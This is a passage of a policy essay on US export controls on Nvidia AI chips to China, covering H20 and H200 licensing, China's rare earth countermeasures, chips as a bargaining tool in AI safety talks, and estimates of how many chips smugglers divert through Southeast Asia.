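Washington interrupted H20 sales to China on 9 April 2025, when it told Nvidia that exporting the chip required a licence. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. Three months later the administration promised to grant licences, partly in exchange for Chinese rare earths. The ban had shown that Washington could cut off supply, but the quick reversal suggested that it would not do so for long.

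Beijing then began to discourage the purchases. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden functions that would let someone track or disable it. Nvidia denied it. The worry may have been sincere, since American lawmakers had proposed making exported chips report their location, but it also gave officials a reason to steer orders towards Huawei. In August officials pressed companies to avoid H20s or justify buying them. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior leaders in Beijing and contributed to the decision.

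The suspicion also weakens the argument that sales give Americans insight into Chinese AI. A chip supplier doesn't normally see what its customers run, and if Nvidia could, Beijing would have a good reason to ban the chips.

Orders for Nvidia's H20 chip did not recover after Washington licensed sales to China again in August 2025. In its next annual report, Nvidia put total H20 revenue under those licences at about $60 million, just over 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter of the ban. On its November earnings call, the company blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift.

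### How many H200s China received

In December 2025, President Trump approved the sale of a much better chip, the H200, to China. Within days Sacks said, citing press reports, that China was rejecting the chip because it wanted semiconductor independence. He was partly right. Beijing later restricted imports, but it did not refuse the chip completely.

Washington was also slow to issue licenses at first. By February 2026 Nvidia had permission to ship only small amounts and had earned nothing from them. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, but in July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler described exports so far as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He also pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200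 Exports to China*.

By then Beijing was limiting sales more than Washington was. In July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should favor Chinese chips for running models. In August the first batches reached ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington allowed each approved company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

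Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of how many chips it sold to China. H200 sales to China came to less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, about 2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, sales in the two quarters suggest a total of roughly 80,000 to 130,000 chips.

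| Stage | H200s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most that Washington's approvals would allow | about 1 million | ten companies, at James's limit for each |
| Most that Beijing was expected to allow | under 200,000 | AsiaOne, July |
| Sold by Nvidia | roughly 80,000–130,000 | estimate from revenue |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | AsiaOne, November |
| Delivered to the mainland | about 10,000 each to several companies | AsiaOne, November |

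The Hong Kong figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with the others. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong. The stock would therefore have had to build up in under four months. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips under licence, its revenue would come to at most about $5,500 a chip, which is far too low. Either the sources overstated the number or Nvidia had not recorded most of these chips as sales to China.

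There is no public count of the H200s in use. If five companies each received 10,000, those chips would add about 3% to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates were already in China.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Licensed H200 sales had therefore fallen back to zero a year after the approval.

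Companies headquartered in China and Hong Kong still accounted for $19.7 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, down from $25.0 billion the year before, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. Their share of the total fell from 19% to 9%. These figures cover all products and count sales by the buyer's headquarters, so they include hardware that Chinese companies use abroad. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's AI data-centre chip market fell from a near monopoly to almost nothing. Chinese companies' dependence on Nvidia has lasted longer outside that market.

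### The government's share

The US government's share of the sales has raised little money. Fifteen percent of $60 million in H20 revenue would be $9 million, and 25% of the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would be about $600 million if the tariff applied to the full sale price. The arrangement is also legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The H20 deal closely resembled an export tax, while the H200 charge is formally an import tariff.

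The charge makes it harder to keep China dependent on American technology. Either Nvidia passes it on to Chinese buyers, which makes Huawei's chips more attractive, or Nvidia absorbs it and has less to spend on research. In the 1930s, by contrast, Germany often paid its neighbours more than the world price for their crops, which helped tie them to the German market. The revenue also gives the US government a small financial reason to keep allowing sales, and lets critics say that it will waive a security concern for money.

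### Whether sales delay Chinese substitutes

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that Nvidia can still sell in China, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders exceeded six million. Nvidia told partners that they might receive 5–10% of their orders, so some buyers probably ordered more than they needed, hoping for a larger share. Nvidia blamed "outdated" export controls for the rush to buy a weaker product (Stan, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, 2026).

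These orders could reflect lock-in, as Huang's supporters can argue, but they could equally reflect a shortage in which companies buy whatever chips they can find. Either could also explain why the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000). It would be better evidence of lock-in if Huawei chips went unsold while buyers waited for Nvidia's.

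Opponents of the sales, such as Chris McGuire, argue that selling hardware to Chinese companies doesn't keep them on American software in the long term. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, extra Nvidia chips add to China's supply without taking customers from Huawei. Beijing can also guarantee Huawei's orders whatever Chinese companies would prefer. In its instructions on the H200, Beijing told companies to use American chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest, and Chinese chips for running models, where switching is easiest. This fits the opponents' view well, because a buyer planning to stop using American chips as soon as it could would do much the same.

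Supporters can reply that even a temporary delay in China's progress is worthwhile. China's chips will improve faster if its best engineers spend their time fixing Huawei's CANN software, and engineers who can get H200s mostly won't bother to. This version of the argument is more convincing because it holds even when Huawei sells every chip it can make. It has never been properly tested, since Beijing let in so few H200s.

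But because Beijing reserves the H200 for training, sales would mainly slow China's progress on training software, and they would do so by giving Chinese developers better chips for training models now. The 200,000 chips Beijing considered admitting could handle about twelve training runs the size of Llama 3.1's at once, each taking ten weeks. The sales would help the United States only if the delay to Huawei outweighed China's gain from those models, and supporters have not published an estimate of how long the delay would last.

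## Trading chip access for concessions, and China's own export controls

Washington can also offer to lift a chip restriction in return for a concession from Beijing. This works only if the restriction hurts China, Washington is able to lift it, and Beijing believes Washington will lift it after getting the concession. Suppose access to a chip is worth $10 billion to China and the concession would cost it $6 billion. The deal is worthwhile to Beijing only if it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of getting and keeping that access. A government that often changes its mind can therefore weaken its own bargaining position, even when the restriction hurts a great deal.

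Using chip controls as leverage in negotiations conflicts with using them to deny China computing power. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, said in August 2023 that Chinese officials had asked her to relax the technology controls and that she had refused: "We don't negotiate on matters of national security." If a lead in compute is worth more than anything Beijing could offer, the United States has no reason to trade the controls away. Negotiators, however, need controls they can give up, ideally ones their own side won't much miss.

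The two aims also interfere with each other. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the administration had frozen new technology controls on China to protect its trade talks. Conversely, if Congress writes a ban into law by passing the AI Overwatch Act, Beijing will have little reason to offer concessions in return for a presidential promise of Blackwell chips. Mixing the two aims also causes problems for allies. Chatham House argues that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable American position to plan around and that Washington's shifts on chips have deprived them of it.

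### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the power behind such controls in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that most traffic in global economic networks passes through hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can monitor that traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples was SWIFT, the Belgian messaging system for bank transfers, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

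Hirschman's theory concerned trade between two countries, while Farrell and Newman's also explains how Washington can block a chip on its way from Taiwan to China. Their theory predicts that targets will look for ways around the hub, and that states with hubs of their own may learn to use them. To do so, a state also needs suitable laws and officials. China already dominated rare earths in 2010, but to punish Japan that year it relied on an informal stoppage that it never admitted. It did not pass a modern export control law until 2020.

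China then began responding faster to American chip rules. On 20 October 2023, three days after BIS announced tighter rules, China said it would require export licenses for graphite. On 3 December 2024, one day after the HBM ban, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use.

The theory explains the timing less well. China had just as strong a hold on rare earths in October 2022, but it responded to the first chip rules with little more than a complaint to the World Trade Organization.

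### The exchange of 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. On 4 April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven of them, and magnets containing them, to any country. President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs two days earlier, so the immediate cause was the tariffs, not chip controls.

China issued licences slowly. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week. Applicants also had to tell Chinese officials who would use the magnets and for what, which gave Beijing information about foreign supply chains, much as Farrell and Newman describe.

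Washington imposed the H20 licence requirement five days after China's rare earth rule. The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut tariffs, and China promised to lift its recent countermeasures. American officials soon complained that rare earth magnets were still not arriving, and in late May Washington stopped sales of chip design software to China. After more talks in London in June, China agreed to issue export licences faster, and Washington allowed the software sales again about five weeks after stopping them.

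In July the administration also promised the H20 licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in Geneva and London, although he had told Congress a month earlier that the administration was not trading chips for rare earths.

The software ban was the better bargaining tool because it hurt immediately and Washington lifted it promptly. The H20 was worth less to Beijing, which within weeks was discouraging companies from buying it. In return for each concession, Washington mainly regained part of a supply it had received until April.

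On 29 September 2025, BIS introduced the affiliates rule to stop firms on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. Any company in which listed firms held at least half the shares faced the same restrictions as those firms. The data firm WireScreen estimated that the rule would cover about 20,000 Chinese companies.

China replied on 9 October by adding five more rare earths to its licensing list. It also added controls on some industrial diamonds and on lithium battery technology, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) recounts. In the largest change, China claimed authority over goods made abroad. From 1 December, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare earth technology.

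These rules closely followed American ones. The 0.1% test works like the *de minimis* rule, and the technology test works like the foreign direct product rule. Ten days after the US introduced its affiliates rule, China adopted its own version, refusing licences to companies at least half owned by firms on its control lists.

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Both sides backed down when he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China agreed to suspend its October controls for a year, and Washington the affiliates rule. China's April licensing requirement stayed in force, although the White House said China would issue broad licences that effectively removed it. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell chips.

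Washington had now paused an export control meant to stop evasion, under pressure from China's own controls. Beijing gave up a three-week-old measure, most of which had not yet taken effect.

### Nexperia

The affiliates rule also disrupted Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple parts for cars and other products but no AI chips. Many of the parts cost a few cents each. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was among the 140 companies that BIS had listed in December 2024, so the new rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

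A day later the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, and a court in Amsterdam soon suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The government cited mismanagement and the risk of losing production to China. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption from the US restrictions.

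China responded by barring exports from the Dongguan plant that packages about 70% of Nexperia's products. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico for lack of chips. After the Busan meeting, China exempted civilian buyers, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. By then Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and the truce did not end that dispute.

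### When the suspensions ran out

In November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions, but only for about two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China extended the suspensions of its October 2025 controls and of a ban on supplying 16 American entities to the same date, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). A ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

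| Measure | Imposed | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare earth, battery and diamond controls | October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 |

Despite the truce, rare earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in November, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told the reporters that Beijing would keep its promises "step by step" so that it would still have something to withhold if Washington became tougher. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group concluded that the United States had gained nothing strategically. That seems too harsh, since most of the October controls have never taken effect.

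Washington announced the remote access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended the pause on the gallium ban. On 1 December, it criticized American export controls again in its reply to a US business advisory, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), but it announced no retaliation. As of early December, China had apparently not acted on its threat.

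China had acted on other disputes during the truce. In June 2026 Washington expanded a list of Chinese companies that it links to the military, and China responded by barring dual-use exports to ten American firms. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) lists MP Materials and USA Rare Earth among them, both of which are trying to build an American supply of magnets. In August China tightened controls on drone parts after measures by two US agencies, a response its commerce ministry called restrained, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

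The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) suggests that Beijing may be holding back from retaliating over chips because Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027 and is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule. The rule's timetable is another reason to wait. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). That period ends around 17 February, so Chinese developers may not feel the full effect until after the truce's January deadline.

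### Which side could hold out longer

A cutoff of rare earths, like a cutoff of oil, hurts much sooner than a cutoff of chips. A car factory uses rare-earth magnets every day and may have to close within weeks of losing its supply.

Either side would need years to replace what the other supplies. In 2024 China refined about 91% of the world's magnet rare earths and made about 94% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. Japan began looking for other suppliers after the 2010 stoppage, but more than a decade later it had only reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to 60%. To move faster, the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to invest $400 million in MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company plans to start up a large magnet plant in 2028. Replacing the scarcer heavy elements, such as dysprosium, may take longer. On the Chinese side,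 Epoch AI does not expect the gap in compute to close this decade.

China also gives up far less revenue than the United States when it uses its export controls. The United States imported about $170 million of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, not counting finished magnets, according to the US Geological Survey. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter of the ban were worth 27 times as much. The main harm to China comes later, because shortages make its competitors profitable. Dysprosium prices in Europe roughly tripled in the weeks after the April rule, which helps anyone trying to finance a refinery outside China.

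This gives China more leverage in a short crisis. The United States probably has more in a long dispute, because refining rare earths is established chemistry, while China has to catch up with chips that keep improving. Both governments can therefore see some benefit in delay, which gives the United States time to build magnet plants and China time to build chip plants.

### Chips in an AI safety agreement

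Some proposals would use chips to obtain cooperation on AI safety. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, draws on nuclear diplomacy, in which countries that renounced nuclear weapons received help with nuclear power. Countries that joined O'Keefe's arrangement would regulate dangerous AI development at home, share the benefits of AI and keep chips from countries that might undermine the arrangement. He would start with the United States and its allies, but Washington could offer China a similar exchange.

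In such a deal, China might agree to limit the size of training runs or to allow outside testing of models before release. Washington could offer a yearly quota of H200s, or computing time in data centres outside China. Rented computing is the safer offer because Washington can stop it at once if China breaks its promise, which it can't do with exported chips. Chipmaking equipment might appeal to Beijing more than either, but it would help China end the dependence on US chips that makes access to them valuable.

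Providing any of these would add to the capability that the agreement tries to limit. The United States had a similar problem in 1994, when it offered North Korea reactors less suited to making bomb material in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The nearest equivalent is a chip such as the H20, which is better at running models than at training them. That distinction has weakened because developers now improve models partly by having them generate and check huge numbers of answers, which mostly involves running them.

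Washington would also need to check that China kept its promise. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from randomly chosen chips matched those records.

If inspectors had a complete register of chips, they would need to examine only a small sample to detect a forbidden run. China has roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If a run used 16,000 of that many chips, it would leave traces on about 0.9% of them, and a random sample of 340 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip with traces (1 − 0.991³⁴⁰ ≈ 0.95).

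The register is the hard part because it would have to cover smuggled and Chinese-made chips as well as newly exported American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that 450,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which would be enough for about 28 such runs at once. Chinese manufacturers supply half of the computing power inside China. Beijing would have to open its own chip plants and data centres to inspectors, and it would probably demand the same access to American ones.

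The two governments have so far kept chips out of their AI safety talks. In September 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The governments still agreed on a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit he added that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

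Beijing accepted these measures without any relaxation of the chip controls, but it gave up little by doing so. It would give up much more by accepting a limit on training runs, and would presumably want something in return.

By then Washington may have less to offer. It can revoke a licence it granted in exchange for magnets and ask for another concession, but each reversal makes its next promise less believable. In the example of the $10 billion chip, if Beijing's confidence in the promise fell from 90% to 50%, the value of the offer would drop from $9 billion to $5 billion, less than the concession would cost. Washington has also already approved the H200 in return for a share of the revenue, with no announced concession from Beijing.

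China's own import limits further reduce the H200's value as an inducement. AsiaOne reported that Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the chip. Blackwell chips, remote computing and chipmaking equipment would probably be worth more to Beijing, but supporters of denying China access are least willing to give those up.

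## Smuggling and resale through third countries

Withholding chips gives Washington leverage only if Chinese buyers can't get them another way. Some get them through diversion, the illegal movement of a chip from its declared buyer or destination to a restricted one. In most of the large cases that American prosecutors have brought, a company in Southeast Asia is the buyer on paper, and servers containing the chips then go on to China.

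### Why smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys a chip for $30,000 and can resell it in China for $45,000. A successful delivery earns $15,000 and a seizure costs $30,000, so the smuggler breaks even if officials seize one chip in three (⅔ × $15,000 = ⅓ × $30,000). In general, the break-even seizure rate is one minus the purchase price divided by the resale price. Punishment lowers this rate, and a $30,000 fine for every seizure would reduce it to one chip in five.

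The markup in this example is 50%, but for Nvidia's newest chips it is now several times that. At the end of 2025, dealers in China were asking about 4 million yuan (roughly $600,000) for a server built around the B300, a restricted Blackwell chip. By June the price had more than doubled, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which summarises Financial Times interviews with the dealers. In October the Chinese business magazine Caijing reported in *倒卖B300* that sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) for a server that cost about $550,000 in the United States. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found prices of up to $3.4 million in November, five to six times the American level. A smuggler who sells at five times the purchase price can lose four of every five servers and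 still break even.

A long chain of resellers shares that markup. Caijing followed a would-be broker who hoped for a commission of about $5,000 a server but spent nearly two months in Shenzhen without closing a sale. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposedly staying, and every person he asked was another middleman. Another broker explained that owners want intermediaries partly because each one distances them from the risk.

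Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that selling controlled chips inside China is legal, although Caijing warns that traders run legal risks in both China and the United States. Under American law, the people most at risk are those who obtain the chips abroad. Chinese developers have strong reasons to buy the chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the think tank CNAS, found that only two of 22 notable models had been trained on Chinese chips, counting models that Chinese developers had built without foreign partners and whose training hardware was publicly known.

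### Who checks the buyer

A server maker earns the same from a sale whether the machine stays in Malaysia or goes on to Shenzhen, and it may lose the order if it checks the buyer carefully. CNAS adds that AI chip companies typically lack the defence industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods.

Checks on buyers stop some orders. In March 2026 American authorities accused three men of trying to buy servers for China through a buyer in Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that they allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 and later tried to order 500 more, but that both deals failed, the first because of a company's compliance controls. Nvidia told CRN that the episode showed its "due diligence process works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). It also says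 that it gives no service or support to diverted systems, which makes them worth less to a buyer. But a smuggler turned away by one supplier can try another, and the public learns of successful attempts only if investigators find them.

BIS has few people to investigate smuggling. CNAS put the bureau's yearly budget for export enforcement at about $55 million, while the smugglers in three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit. Congress has now approved an extra $44 million, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls, according to Gerut.

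Penalties have also grown. In a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported that 17 people had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that monetary penalties across all export control cases had risen eighteen-fold. But most of the money has little to do with smuggled AI chips. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in China-related chip penalties in the year to May 2026, more than 80% of which came from two American companies. Applied Materials paid $252 million over chipmaking equipment worth half that amount, and Cadence agreed to pay $95 million over design technology.

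*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that in several recent cases, investigators worked out how chips were diverted from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the chips are probably running in China, where American officials can't seize them. Smugglers therefore face little risk of losing the goods, and deterrence depends on prison and fines, which don't reach people who stay in China.

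### The Supermicro indictment

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a former sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. They alleged a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through another company that posed as the customer.

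On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and for customers in China. Some of those customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military.

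The indictment also alleges that Liaw pressed Supermicro's compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review" when they raised concerns about suspicious purchases, according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). In July 2025 he allegedly texted Shao asking him to order 256 servers quickly. Prosecutors say the defendants sometimes showed inspectors dummy servers after the real ones had left for China. If these allegations are true, an inspection can miss diverted servers, and a company's own executives can have more reason to evade its rules than to enforce them.

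Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Sun pleaded guilty in October, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Refusing to sell to a named company does little good if someone else can order for it, and the text about 256 servers is dated five months after Supermicro says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed.

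### The Megaspeed investigation

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed either, but according to AP, they allege in the December indictment that it helps move Nvidia technology to China behind a cloud business it presents as lawful. The company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in about three years. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Cotton's office repeated press reports that Megaspeed's purchases made up nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales the year before, and that Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were almost empty.

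The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June. That same month, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since opened a criminal investigation.

Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and complies with American export rules. Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). As of mid-November, the police were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Jensen Huang told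 Congress in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, and promised to look further. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations.

### Earthmade and smaller cases

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling, conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to launder money. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries, which prosecutors identify as Malaysia and Singapore. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and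 October 2024. The allegations are unproven. They concern sales in 2023 and 2024, so the arrest came about two years after the last alleged sale.

Prosecutors describe one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight. Other cases are far smaller. In one, in Florida, prosecutors told a court that a fake property company had helped send 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China, and that officers had stopped two more shipments.

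### How many chips reach China

CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It repeatedly simulated two routes, one in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them, and another in which cloud companies buy large volumes directly and send some on. It based the number and size of these operations on press reports. As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces, found 132 listings for controlled chips and calculated that the sellers claimed to have around 100,000 H100s in total.

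That check could easily mislead. If ten brokers advertise the same server, a count of listings includes it ten times, and Caijing's account suggests that many brokers advertise servers they don't have. CNAS's estimate could also be too low, because a company that arranges its own purchases has no need to advertise and may never speak to a journalist.

Epoch AI started instead with a list of public allegations, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About nine-tenths came from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. For Supermicro, Epoch AI counted the full $2.5 billion, although the March indictment specifically described only $510 million worth of servers as reaching China. For Megaspeed, it counted the difference between two figures in press reports: the company had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The other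 50,000 may be in China, or Megaspeed may have put some of them elsewhere. Epoch AI may also have counted some chips twice, because it treated the two cases as separate and prosecutors now allege that Supermicro servers went to Megaspeed's customers.

The list leaves out smuggling that nobody has discovered. The Earthmade case, for instance, became public five months after Epoch AI published its total. Epoch AI discounted the allegations for errors, then accounted for undiscovered smuggling by assuming that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of the total, most likely about 25%. This assumption affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived, a detection rate of 25% implies a true total of 600,000, while 80% implies about 190,000 and 10% implies 1.5 million. Epoch AI based the 25% figure partly on research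 into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is no strong reason to expect chip smuggling to be detected at a similar rate.

Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each sells. It gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the method based on allegations. Combining the two produced the estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging two skewed distributions raises the median and narrows the range. The range is probably too narrow, because both methods rely on some of the same news reports.

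| Estimate | Year | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more of the newer chips. The estimates are also not fully independent, since ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's model of the Chinese market.

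Official records provide firmer evidence, but only of a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together, the purchases and shipments equal about 0.6% of the sum in the Supermicro case.

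C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low, because it counted a chip only when a document named it and buyers often hide chips inside large mixed orders (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). The records are more useful for identifying the buyers, most of which are institutions with ties to the government and the defence industry. Costello (2026), writing for the data firm WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and similarly found that the Chinese military was still obtaining Nvidia chips through a network of 374 companies, although the controls had caused friction and shortages.

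### What smuggling does to the controls

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the world's. The United States has roughly 70% of the world's computing power, so the smuggled chips were equal to about 4% of the American total, or between 2% and 10% across Epoch AI's range. Smuggling therefore matters a great deal to Chinese developers, but China remains far behind the United States. Without smuggling, the American lead in computing power would be about 10 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

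The number of chips the controls kept from China, even after smuggling, depends on how many it would have bought without them. If China would have bought a fifth of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or 4 million, then smuggling replaced about a sixth of them. The one-fifth share is a guess, but the true share would have to be implausibly low for smuggling to have replaced most of the lost chips.

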